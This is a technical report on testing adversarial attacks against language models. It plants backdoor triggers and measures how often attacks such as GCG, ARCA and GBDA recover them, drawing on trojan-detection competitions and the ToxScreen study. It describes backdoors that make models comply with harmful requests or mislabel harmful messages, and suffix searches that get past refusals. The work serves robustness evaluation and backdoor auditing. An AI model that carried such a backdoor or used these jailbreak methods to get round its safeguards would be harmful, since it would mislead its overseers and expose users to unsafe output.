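# Planted-trigger recovery rates as estimates of how much an attack misses

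## What a failed attack shows and why evaluators plant triggers

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Developers train most chat models to decline certain requests and avoid certain outputs, such as abuse or instructions for making weapons. An adversarial prompt is an input that makes the model produce such an output anyway. Researchers usually look for these prompts with automated searches, called attacks. To test an attack, an evaluator modifies a model so that certain inputs, called planted triggers, are sure to work, then runs the attack and counts how many triggers it finds. The share it finds, called the recovery rate, helps evaluators judge attacks that found nothing.

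Such attacks matter because people cite them to support robustness claims, which say that no input within stated limits makes the model produce a stated forbidden behaviour. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe the limits in terms of the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and warn that without them a claim is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. For a chat model, the limits might be that the attacker writes only the user's message, controls at most 30 tokens of it, can read the model's weights, and wins if the reply contains a word from a fixed list.

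One working input refutes a claim of this kind, but no number of failed attempts proves it, which is why the 2019 guide calls robustness a "negative goal." Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. A system that fails on one input in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million random trials. Evaluators therefore search deliberately for the worst input. A failed attack is a search that ends, within its budget, without finding a working input.

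### How an attack searches over token sequences

GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers and about 10<sup>94</sup> twenty-token ones. An evaluator with enough time can try every two-token trigger. For longer triggers, an attacker needs guidance about where to search, which is harder to get for text than for images. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly and follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's output changes fastest, but can't make such small changes to a token because there are no intermediate values between tokens.

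Most attacks on text use the gradient anyway, as a hint about which token to try next. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced an attack of this type under the name ARCA. It looks for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ that make the following sum large:

$$\phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

Here $\phi$ scores how well the pair matches the behaviour the evaluator is looking for, $p(o \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the output after that prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the weight between the two. ARCA works on one position at a time and holds the others fixed. It ranks every token in the vocabulary for that position with a fast approximation that combines an exact term with gradients averaged over several random tokens. Then it computes the true sum for the few highest-ranked tokens, keeps the best,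 and moves to the next position. The run ends when the model produces $o$ from $x$ and the score passes a threshold, or when the attack reaches its maximum number of iterations.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, which keeps a table with a probability for every token at every position and adjusts the whole table by gradient descent. At the end, taking the most probable token at each position gives a prompt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, uses gradients to propose replacements at all positions of an adversarial suffix, tests a random selection of them exactly, and makes the single best swap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each for a suffix of only 20 tokens, or 256,000 queries in a space of 10<sup>94</sup> sequences.

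All of these searches can miss a working prompt. They use a gradient to approximate the effect of replacing a token, and Jones and colleagues note that the approximation gets worse as the replacement gets farther from the current token. If the token that would complete a working prompt is far away, the attack may rank it low and never test it. The attack may also settle on a sequence that no single swap improves, or run out of steps.

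### Two explanations for the same failure

An attack can fail either because no working input exists within the limits, in which case the model is robust, or because one exists and the search was too weak to find it. The result looks the same in both cases.

Weak searches are common, so an evaluator cannot rule out that an attack failed because the search was weak. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences using large budgets and methods tuned to each defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports a gap, for attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads while it works. On the open model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded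 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for attacks that revised themselves against the defence.

Evaluators can separate the explanations by building a case in which the first cannot be true. The 2019 guide already advised anyone with a new attack to try it on models that are insecure by design. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a systematic test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They replaced only the last layer of a defended classifier, training the new layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial version within the permitted distance. Then they ran the attack from the original evaluation. On one defence, it found an adversarial image in 4% of cases, when it should have found one in every case.

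The cause was a bug that let some layers of the network change during the attack when they should have stayed frozen. With the bug fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test. When Zimmermann and colleagues ran it against the real defence, accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen defences failed the test. Such a failure doesn't refute the robustness claim. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to an error in a proof, after which the theorem may still be true but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it.

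### Planted triggers, known-solution tests and natural prompts

Evaluators have two ways to make sure that a working input exists for a language model. The first is to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour trained into the model so that it appears when a chosen trigger is in the input. The evaluator knows that a planted trigger works because the model was trained to respond to it. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, did this on a large scale ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 trigger-target pairs, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Competitors received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

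Evaluators can also leave the model unmodified and first find a working input with a slower method that does not share the attack's weaknesses. In a known-solution test, they find this input by brute force, then run the attack on the same search task without giving it the answer.

Planting lets the evaluator choose what the triggers look like and how many there are, but the evaluator then tests the attack on a model that extra training has altered. A known-solution test leaves the model unchanged, but it only contains problems that brute force can solve, and brute force is slow.

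A robustness claim rules out natural adversarial prompts, which are inputs that cause forbidden behaviour even though nobody planted them. A solution in a known-solution test is similar because nobody planted it either, but the output it produces is usually harmless.

### Carlini and colleagues' test of 2023

The best-known test of this type for language models is in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023). The researchers began with a failed attack, mainly on Vicuna, a chat model that its developers had fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, in part to prevent toxic replies. They took harmless conversations, let the attack control up to 30 tokens of the user's text, and counted a success when the reply contained the toxic words the attack targeted. In a chat format, a marker that opens the assistant's turn always follows the user's text, so the attacker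 never controls the last tokens before the reply. This makes the task harder than the one Jones and colleagues designed ARCA for.

On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded 6% of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 8% when they came after it. GBDA succeeded 0% and 1% of the time, respectively. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that Vicuna is fairly robust.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with cases whose solutions they already knew. They worked backwards, because trying to find a prompt for a target word chosen in advance would have been hopeless. They took many short text fragments from Wikipedia, put either every token sequence of a given length or a random million of them in front of each fragment, and recorded which token the model produced next each time. Some fragments nearly always get the same continuation. For example, the model follows "Barack" with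 "Obama" almost whatever comes before it, but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket instead. They used fragments with a small but real spread of continuations as test cases, and the target in each was the least likely token that had turned up.

Carlini and colleagues fixed the prevalence of that token at one in a million. The tasks came in eight sets of varying difficulty, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target token, even if brute force had found a different one. They also let the attacks use up to ten times as many tokens as the original solution needed.

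| Tokens the attack controls | Tasks ARCA passed | Tasks GBDA passed |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the original solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% on these tasks by construction. ARCA, the stronger of the two attacks, missed nearly nine tasks in ten, and it still missed more than two thirds when allowed ten times as many tokens.

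Carlini and colleagues concluded from this that the attacks were "simply not powerful enough to distinguish between robust and non-robust defenses", so the failure of such attacks does not prove robustness. They did not conclude that Vicuna was vulnerable, and they left the true robustness of aligned text models as an open question. They labelled as a conjecture the stronger claim that a better attack "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". They based it on the fact that the attacks missed solutions that certainly existed, and that adversarial images succeeded every time against models that also accept images.

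The known-solution tests used only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models needed too much compute, and their target tokens were not toxic. Carlini and colleagues argue that the results still bear on aligned models because GPT-2 is easier to attack, so an attack that fails there is unlikely to do better against an aligned model. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't make ARCA's 11.1% success rate in these tests an estimate of its chances on Vicuna. In the toxicity experiment, ARCA succeeded against GPT-2 67% of the time with its tokens before the question and 84% with them after it. The same attack on the same model therefore scored from 11% to 84%, depending on the task. The known-solution tasks were hard, with a deliberately rare target and often far fewer than 30 tokens to work with. The tests do establish that ARCA and GBDA regularly missed inputs that existed, which is enough to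 support the inference that Carlini and colleagues drew.

These figures are history. They describe two attacks as they stood in 2023, and stronger ones, GCG among them, followed within the same year.

### Four quantities that go by the name of recall

In statistics, recall is the share of relevant items that a method finds. In work on attacks, the word is used for at least four different quantities, and a recall percentage is hard to use unless the reader knows which one is meant.

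Recovery rate can mean the chance that an attack finds a given planted trigger. This is exact recovery, in which the attack returns the trigger itself or a string close to it by a stated measure. The Trojan Detection Challenge used "recall" in roughly this sense, to score how closely competitors' triggers matched the wording of the planted ones.

Another is the chance that the attack finds any input that produces the target behaviour, which this report calls functional recovery. Carlini and colleagues' pass rate is of this type. The competition had a separate score for whether the submitted triggers worked, the reverse-engineered attack success rate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses "recall" only for closeness to the true triggers and has a separate measure for whether the predicted triggers work.

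Recall can also mean the share of vulnerable models that an attack detects. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), whose brute-force method Carlini and colleagues followed, reports a similar measure for single images. It compares a standard gradient attack with exhaustive and random search in small slices of the space around each image. On an undefended classifier, one run of the gradient attack broke 92% of the images that at least one of the methods could break. On a classifier with a defence that makes gradients misleading, one run broke 63% of such images and twenty restarts broke 91%. These figures are upper bounds on the true shares, because the count leaves out any breakable images that all the methods missed.

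The last quantity is the share of all working inputs that the attack finds. An evaluator can't calculate it without knowing how many working inputs exist, and nobody knows that for prompts of realistic length.

An attack can always find a working input and still be unlikely to find a particular one. Suppose that one in a million of GPT-2's 2.5 billion two-token sequences solves some task, which gives about 2,500 solutions. An attack that returns exactly one solution per run always succeeds, but each run finds only 0.04% of the solutions. If the attack is equally likely to return any of them, it also has a 0.04% chance of returning the one recorded from a brute-force search.

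Any single working input refutes a robustness claim, so assessing the claim requires the attack's natural recall, which is the probability that it finds at least one natural adversarial prompt, if any exist, for the model and forbidden behaviour in the claim. The share of vulnerable models detected is an average of this probability over a collection of models, so it is useful to the extent that the collection resembles the model in question. An attack that always finds some working input may still have a tiny chance of finding a particular trigger. The share of all working inputs found matters to a developer who wants to fix every vulnerability, but a claim that there are none does not depend on it.

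A planted test measures planted recall, the probability that the attack recovers a trigger drawn from the planted set. The evaluator plants triggers, reruns the failed attack with the same settings and budget, and estimates planted recall from the share of triggers recovered. To apply this estimate to natural recall, the evaluator needs a transfer assumption, that planted recall equals natural recall or differs from it by a known amount. A probability formula then combines the estimate with the original failure and with how likely a vulnerability seemed beforehand, and gives the confidence that the robustness claim now deserves.

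## Deciding what counts as recovering a trigger

An evaluator who plants triggers and reruns a failed attack has to decide which of the strings the attack returns count as recoveries. The same attack can score close to zero on exact recovery, which requires the planted trigger or a close match, and close to 100% on functional recovery, which accepts any string that works.

Which score matters depends on the claim. Suppose someone has poisoned a chat model so that it stops refusing harmful requests whenever a prompt ends in a secret word. An auditor who claims that a search would have uncovered the word needs exact recovery, because finding a different string that gets past the refusals leaves the word unknown and still working. Functional recovery is the relevant score if a developer claims that nothing gets past the refusals, since any working string would disprove that.

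### How the Trojan Detection Challenge scored its entries

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge scored every entry both ways and ranked teams by the average. The targets were strings nobody would want a model to produce. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) give an example in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*: a sentence about investing in a company called Magic Leap made the model output a command that damages a Linux system. Their team won the contest for the smaller of the two models, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

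The score for exact recovery, called Recall, relies on BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU counts how many words and short runs of words one text shares with another, penalises texts that are too short, and gives a number from 0 to 1. For a target $j$ with planted triggers $T_j$ and submitted strings $S_j$, Maloyan and colleagues define Recall as

$$\text{Recall}(j) = \frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j} \max_{s \in S_j} \text{BLEU}(s, t)$$

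For each planted trigger, the organisers found the submitted string most similar to it. They averaged these highest similarity scores over the ten triggers for each target, then over the targets.

The organisers scored functional recovery with the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). They ran the model on the submitted strings, always taking the most probable next token, and stopped when the output was as long as the target. REASR is the average BLEU similarity between these outputs and the targets.

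Maloyan and colleagues report both scores for several attacks on the smaller model. PEZ and UAT are two other attacks that use gradients to choose tokens.

| Attack | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GCG, from its public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, winning entry | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning entry nearly always produced the target, but its strings had little in common with the planted triggers. The attacks also rank differently on the two scores. ARCA has the lowest Recall in the table and the second-highest REASR, while UAT has the second-highest Recall and the lowest REASR.

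The two GCG entries differ far more in REASR than in Recall. Straznickas and colleagues modified GCG to give extra weight to the least likely token of the target, because a single wrong token can make the whole output go wrong. They also tuned the attack's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. Starting the search from a known trigger for a different target often made it much faster, and it sometimes finished in one to three steps. They used the triggers given to teams as starting points. An attacker who faces a model with no known triggers doesn't have these starting points, and an evaluator who reruns a failed attack should withhold them too.

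### Correcting for chance

Even a Recall as low as 0.167 overstates what the attack achieved. Short English texts share words by accident, so randomly guessed sentences also score above zero. The random baseline is the score that random guessing gets on the same test with the same number of tries. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports a random baseline of 0.14 for sentences drawn from the same kind of text as the known triggers.

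A standard correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.167 - 0.14}{1 - 0.14} \approx 0.03$$

Even the corrected score of 0.03 may be too high. Straznickas and colleagues put the baseline at about 14–16%, and Maloyan and colleagues at 14–17%. With a baseline of 16% the corrected score falls to 0.008, and with 17% it is slightly below zero, so the best entry in the competition may have done no better than guessing.

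All the other attacks in the table scored below the 0.14 baseline, which doesn't mean they avoided the planted triggers. Gradient attacks tend to return jumbles of unrelated tokens, which probably share fewer words with an English sentence than another English sentence does. Recall therefore partly measures whether a string reads like English.

Each extra string submitted also raises the chance of an accidental match. According to Maloyan and colleagues, the winning team submitted 20 strings for each target, and Recall counts only the best match for each planted trigger. A baseline computed from one guess per target would therefore be too low.

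### Why an average similarity is not a count

Straznickas and colleagues report that no participant correctly identified the planted triggers. The corrected score therefore does not mean that the attack recovered 3% of the 800 triggers teams had to find, which would be about 25.

The discrepancy arises because Recall averages similarities, and very different results can have the same average. An attack that returned a sixth of the triggers word for word and matched nothing in the rest would score about 0.167. An attack that returned no complete trigger but matched a few words of each could score the same. The correction for chance moves both scores to the same new value. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* warns that the competition's Recall "cannot be interpreted as classical detection recall in the binary sense".

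REASR is also an average similarity, but scores near the top of the scale are mostly unambiguous. If the average is 0.987, at most 2.6% of the outputs can have a similarity below 0.5. ARCA's 0.358 is harder to interpret, since it could mean that about a third of the outputs were perfect or that all of them were partly right.

To count recovered triggers, an evaluator has to decide in advance how similar a string must be to a planted trigger, and then mark each trigger as recovered or missed. This gives the number of successes and the number of trials needed to estimate planted recall. The evaluator should apply the same threshold to random guesses.

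### Why searches end at unintended triggers

Maloyan and colleagues use the term "unintended trigger" for a string that produces the target by accident. In the competition, these were easy to find. Even simple gradient-free evolutionary searches found strings that forced the targets, and most participants scored close to 100% on REASR. One participant's account, *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, describes getting almost every string to work before trying changes that might raise Recall.

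An experiment by Straznickas and colleagues helps explain why the searches didn't end at the planted triggers. They started GCG at planted triggers and watched whether it moved. If a trigger were the best input in its neighbourhood, GCG would stay there. It stayed at about 33% of the triggers in the model used for the final ranking, and at only 5.5% in the model that the organisers had released earlier for practice. From the rest, it moved to a string that made the target more likely.

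For most of the planted triggers, then, even a search that started at the planted trigger would have moved away from it. GCG searches for the input that makes the target most probable, and the planted trigger usually isn't that input. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives to single out the planted triggers, but none worked. A low exact score in such a model mostly reflects the difference between what the attack searches for and what the evaluator counts. It gives little information about whether the attack can find working inputs.

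### GCG's results on ToxScreen

The competition's targets were fixed strings. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested recovery for broader behaviours. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the trigger made it comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The trigger was the single token "pls", a phrase about the year being 2027, a reference to Joe Biden, or a style of writing.

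*ToxScreen* defines success in two ways. Functional recovery means that adding the method's string to many test prompts produces the behaviour much more often than in a clean model. Exact recovery means that the string "coincides with the planted trigger".

GCG succeeds under one of the two definitions and fails under the other. Hughes and colleagues used it to search for five-token suffixes that would make a model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". They also ran a variant that lowers the model's internal signal for refusal. Both methods found suffixes that got past the models' refusals, and the variant found stronger ones, but neither ever found the planted trigger. A companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues reports an exact recovery rate of 0% for both methods, compared with 42% for a scan of the vocabulary that also measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible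 for refusal.

The 0% comes partly from the search settings. A five-token suffix can contain "pls" but can't be identical to it. An evaluator who plants one-token triggers and searches for five-token strings should therefore say whether a longer string that contains the trigger counts as a recovery.

String matching also works poorly when the trigger is a concept. For the Biden backdoor, Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. The model had learned to associate the behaviour with prominent American politicians in general. An attack that returned "Barack Obama" would fail an exact match against "Joe Biden", even though an auditor could learn most of what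 there was to know about the trigger from it.

### Adding the answer to the candidate pool

The best exact-recovery result in *ToxScreen* came from a simple method called token look-up. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, at the position where the trigger appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

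Chance can't explain this. A random ordering would put the trigger first about once in 24,000 settings. But 14 out of 28 isn't a recovery rate for an auditor either, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to the pool. The chance of recovering a trigger by look-up is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{recovered}) = P(\text{in the pool}) \times P(\text{ranked first} \mid \text{in the pool})$$

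Adding the trigger fixes the first factor, the chance that the method comes up with the trigger, at 1. The 50% therefore estimates only the second factor, the chance that the method recognises a trigger once it has one to test.

How much this matters depends on the trigger. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token about 19% of the time. If the ranking worked as well as in the experiment, recovery would fall from 50% to about 9%. An auditor could avoid this loss by testing all 128,000 tokens, which would take roughly five times the compute. But there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers, too many to test each on 150 prompts. A pool of single tokens would never contain a phrase such as "the year is 2027" unless someone added it.

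The companion post describes a somewhat different pool of 12,000 random tokens and a curated dictionary of triggers. A dictionary is a fair part of an attack if its compiler doesn't know which triggers the evaluator planted. The evaluator can then count any planted trigger missing from the dictionary as a miss, and the recovery rate covers both factors.

### When random tokens also work

In some settings, the trigger ranking first meant little. On the Qwen3-4B model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label, and Hughes and colleagues call the trigger's first place there "vacuous". When thousands of candidates work on nearly all of 150 prompts, many will be tied or within a prompt or two of each other, and an auditor would have no reason to single out the top one.

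Llama-3.1-8B is a less extreme case. One planted trigger made it comply with 97% of harmful requests and ranked first, but the median random candidate scored 53% for the same behaviour. In other cases, some tokens outscored the planted trigger, which ranked 23rd on the OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th on Qwen3-4B for refusals. An evaluator should therefore report both the trigger's rank and how far its score exceeds the other candidates' scores.

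These results don't fit the paper's abstract, which says that look-up "recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective". Half of the settings are missing from the 14, or 11 of the 28 if the top three places count. Some of these misses are probably backdoors that never took hold. The best backdoor for a negative tone worked only 5% of the time in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B, for example, and an attack can't be blamed for missing a trigger that doesn't work. But this doesn't seem to explain all of them. In OLMo-3-7B, the strongest backdoor for mislabelling harmful messages worked 100% of the time, and yet look-up ranked a trigger for that behaviour 23rd. (The 100% is for the strongest of several backdoors, so the two figures may belong to different ones.)

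The body of the paper supports a narrower claim that look-up identifies a trigger if the backdoor works, the trigger is in the pool, and few other tokens work equally well. The abstract also includes the caveat that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

### Partial matches in the 2024 competition

A competition held in 2024 produced many cases between exact recovery and no recovery. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe poisoning five copies of the chat model LLaMA-2, each with its own trigger. Adding the trigger to any question made the model give harmful answers. Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added it to every question in a private test set, and a separate model rated how safe the answers were. Only this rating counted, so the competition rewarded functional recovery, whether or not a string resembled the trigger.

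The ratings are on a different scale for each model. To compare them, one can calculate what percentage of the injected trigger's effect a string reproduces, where questions without a trigger score 0% and the trigger itself scores 100%.

| Injected trigger | Submitted string | Share of the trigger's effect |
|---|---|---|
| ILoveAppleJuice | ILoveAppleJuice | 100% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | GlobalWarmingIsReal | 98% |
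| SpyL4bb | broL4bbIll | 97% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | GlobalactlyidesIsReal | 91% |
| CalatheaOrnata | primitiveVigentDragakh | 66% |

In the organisers' own trials, which used a different set of questions, random strings also reproduced between 2% and 30% of the planted trigger's effect, depending on the model. The strings in the table all scored well above that range.

Most people would count a string that is only missing an exclamation mark as a recovery. The string "broL4bbIll" is harder to judge. Turning it into "SpyL4bb" takes six single-character edits, and "SpyL4bb" is only seven characters long, so a test based on edit distance would treat the two as almost unrelated. But both contain "L4bb", and the submitted string has nearly the full effect. The shared fragment probably causes most of that effect, although nobody tested it alone. An auditor who searched the training data for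 "L4bb" would have found the poisoned examples.

The string in the last row has no obvious fragment in common with the trigger but has about two thirds of its effect. On the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", a string that shared no token with the trigger had 123% of its effect. Rando and colleagues write that this was the only submission to outdo an injected trigger, but their results for that model include another, at 110%.

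Ranking the teams by exact recovery would have changed the winner. TML, which came first, didn't return any trigger exactly. Krystof Mitka, who came second, returned one exactly and another that lacked only the exclamation mark. He had help that an auditor might not have: five models to compare, and a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English. Comparing the models showed him which tokens the poisoning had changed most, which for one model were "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". He used the hint to guess the rest.

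### Choosing the score from the claim

An evaluator testing a robustness claim should use functional recovery and take the definition of success from the claim. If the claim is that the model never produces a forbidden reply, a string that works on a single prompt counts as a recovery. Averages over many prompts, like those in *ToxScreen* and the 2024 competition, suit triggers meant to work on any prompt, but they would hide a string that works only occasionally.

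Functional recovery needs a random baseline just as much as Recall does. On the Qwen3-4B classifier, trying two random tokens has about a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that works, so even a perfect score there would be almost no evidence of an attack's quality. Planting can cause this problem by making a model easier to break in general. Comparing the model with a copy trained the same way but without the poisoned examples shows how much of an attack's success is due to the planted backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained such copies. The planted triggers worked between 83% and 100% of the time on three of their classifiers, and no token stood out in the same way on the clean copies.

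The evaluator should also try every recovered string on the original model, the one the robustness claim is about. If a string works there within the claim's limits, it refutes the claim, and the recovery rate no longer matters.

Exact recovery understates an attack's strength, so using it to score a robustness claim gives the claim too little credit. GCG's exact recovery rate on *ToxScreen* was 0%, but it did find working inputs in the poisoned models. Its failure on another model is therefore some evidence of robustness, though less than its functional score suggests if the poisoned models were unusually easy to break. An evaluator who saw only the 0% might dismiss that failure as worthless evidence.

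How close a match has to be depends on what the auditor will do with it. An auditor who claims that a search would have found a hidden trigger should use exact recovery. A fragment is enough for searching training data, and if the trigger is a concept, any example of it should count. Some auditors only want to know whether anyone has tampered with the model. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting tampering is probably much easier than finding the trigger. Neither recovery score measures how well a method detects tampering, so these auditors need to count how often it flags poisoned models and how often it flags clean ones by mistake.

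Scoring an audit by functional recovery makes the search look far better than it is. From the winning REASR of 0.987, a developer could conclude that a hidden trigger has little chance of going undetected, but no team in the competition identified the planted triggers. They might then train the model to ignore the strings the attack returned and release it with the planted triggers still working.

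## Planting triggers and running a fair test

After the evaluator has decided what counts as a recovery, mistakes in running the test can still raise or lower the recovery rate, even if the attack's strength stays the same. The precautions below are in the order an evaluator needs them.

### Fixing the attack before planting

The evaluator should write down the attack's settings before planting any triggers, so that the recovery rate describes the attack whose failure supports the robustness claim. An evaluator who plants triggers first may be tempted to give the attack more steps when it misses one, and the recovery rate would then describe a stronger attack.

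The settings include what the attacker can see (the weights, the output probabilities or only the text), how many tokens the attack controls, and where in the prompt they go. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports that GCG's success rate changes substantially when it builds a prefix instead of a suffix, or when its tokens move to another place in the prompt. An attack that writes only suffixes will miss any trigger that works only at the start of a prompt. Those misses should count if the robustness claim covers the whole prompt, but not if the claim covers only suffixes.

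One number is not enough to describe the budget. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a software toolbox for attacking language models, recommends recording the number of queries, the time taken and the number of computing operations. The toolbox also separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample replies to it. GCG uses most of its budget on the search, while some other attacks make small random changes to a prompt and sample a very large number of replies.

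Repeated runs also count towards an attack's budget. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, the agent could write 25,000 tokens before naming ten suspected behaviours. Repeating runs gives a more precise estimate of the chance that one run succeeds. But if the original attack ran only once, the evaluator should report the average over the runs, because counting a trigger as recovered when any of 16 runs found it would describe an attack with 16 times the budget.

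### Confirming that each trigger fires

Planting a backdoor sometimes fails, so the evaluator should test every trigger on prompts that were not in the training data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of four models, with rare words such as "kerfuffle" and "widdershins" as triggers. Every backdoor worked on at least 87 of 100 unseen prompts. The study also kept a copy of each prompt without the trigger, which an evaluator can use to check that the trigger causes the behaviour and the prompt alone does not.

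Comparing the model with the original serves the same purpose if the behaviour sometimes appears anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its hidden behaviour, and confirmed that it showed the behaviour more often than the original model.

A trigger that fires on 87% of prompts can still cause false misses. If the attack tries each candidate on a single prompt, it will reject the true trigger 13% of the time. Before running the attack, the evaluator should test whether each trigger fires under the same conditions, with the same prompts and the same rule for choosing output tokens, and remove any that fail. Removing them afterwards would make it easy to explain away inconvenient misses.

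### Confirming that the trigger reaches the model

A trigger can work in the evaluator's own script but fail in the software that runs the attack. Before a prompt reaches the model, this software adds markers for the user's and assistant's turns, may shorten a long conversation, and converts the text into tokens. If it shortens the conversation by dropping the oldest text, it removes a trigger at the start. The model then replies normally, and the trigger is logged as not working.

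*AdversariaLLM* lists several such faults in widely used software, including wrong limits on input length and turn markers that differ from the developer's. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test gives the model a different input the next day. The paper's toolbox stores every token the model receives at each step, so an evaluator can look for the trigger's tokens directly.

Many programs process several prompts at once to save time, which can change the replies even when the model always picks its most probable token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard software gave the same reply to a prompt run in a group as to that prompt run alone in only 19% of cases, compared with 71% for the toolbox's corrected version.

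The opposite error is to count a recovery that no user could type. Attacks such as GCG choose tokens directly, but most users of a hosted model can only send text. When software converts the attack's tokens to text and back, the end of the string may merge with the start of whatever follows, producing different tokens. Earlier tools checked the string on its own and missed these merges. In 3,000 GCG runs, checking the whole conversation ruled out about 2% more candidates than the older check, and 94% of the runs had at least one such candidate. This check and other token-handling fixes together raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with no change to the model or the attack algorithm. An evaluator should convert each recovered token sequence to text, submit it the way a user would, and count it only if it still works.

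### Hiding the triggers from whoever tunes the attack

Most attacks have settings to tune, and tuning them on the planted triggers inflates the recovery rate. Just knowing that every trigger is a three-word English phrase is enough to inflate it, because the person tuning the attack can narrow the search. An attacker looking for natural adversarial prompts has no such hint.

The usual remedy is to plant a separate set of triggers for tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models to develop their tools, but their published results seem to include those models. For one behaviour used in development, they report the number of successes in 64 runs. That total equals 16 runs on each of the four models with that behaviour, and two of those four were in the development set. A stricter test would exclude the development models.

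If tuning improves the attack, the evaluator has to run the improved version on the original model too. Otherwise the recovery rate is for a different attack from the one that failed on the original model.

### Random guesses with the same number of tries

The success of random guessing depends heavily on the trigger's length. Suppose an evaluator plants a one-token trigger that fires anywhere in the user's message, in a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. GCG then searches for a 20-token suffix with its usual 256,000 queries. A random 20-token suffix contains the trigger about once in 6,400 tries, so 256,000 random suffixes would almost certainly include the trigger, and would contain it about 40 times on average.

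If the trigger were two tokens that had to appear side by side, the same number of random guesses would have about a 0.03% chance of finding it, so any substantial recovery rate would be due to the attack. The guesses have to use the same length, position, number of queries and definition of success as the attack.

### Running the attack on an unplanted copy

Planting a backdoor can change a model in ways unrelated to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoors changed the models' behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which harmful triggers made models behave worse even on inputs without the trigger. The evaluator therefore also needs results from a copy trained without the poisoned examples.

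Suppose the attack succeeds in 60% of runs on planted models and 50% of runs on unplanted copies. If succeeding through a planted trigger is independent of succeeding without one, the planted triggers produce a success in only 20% of the runs that would otherwise have failed.

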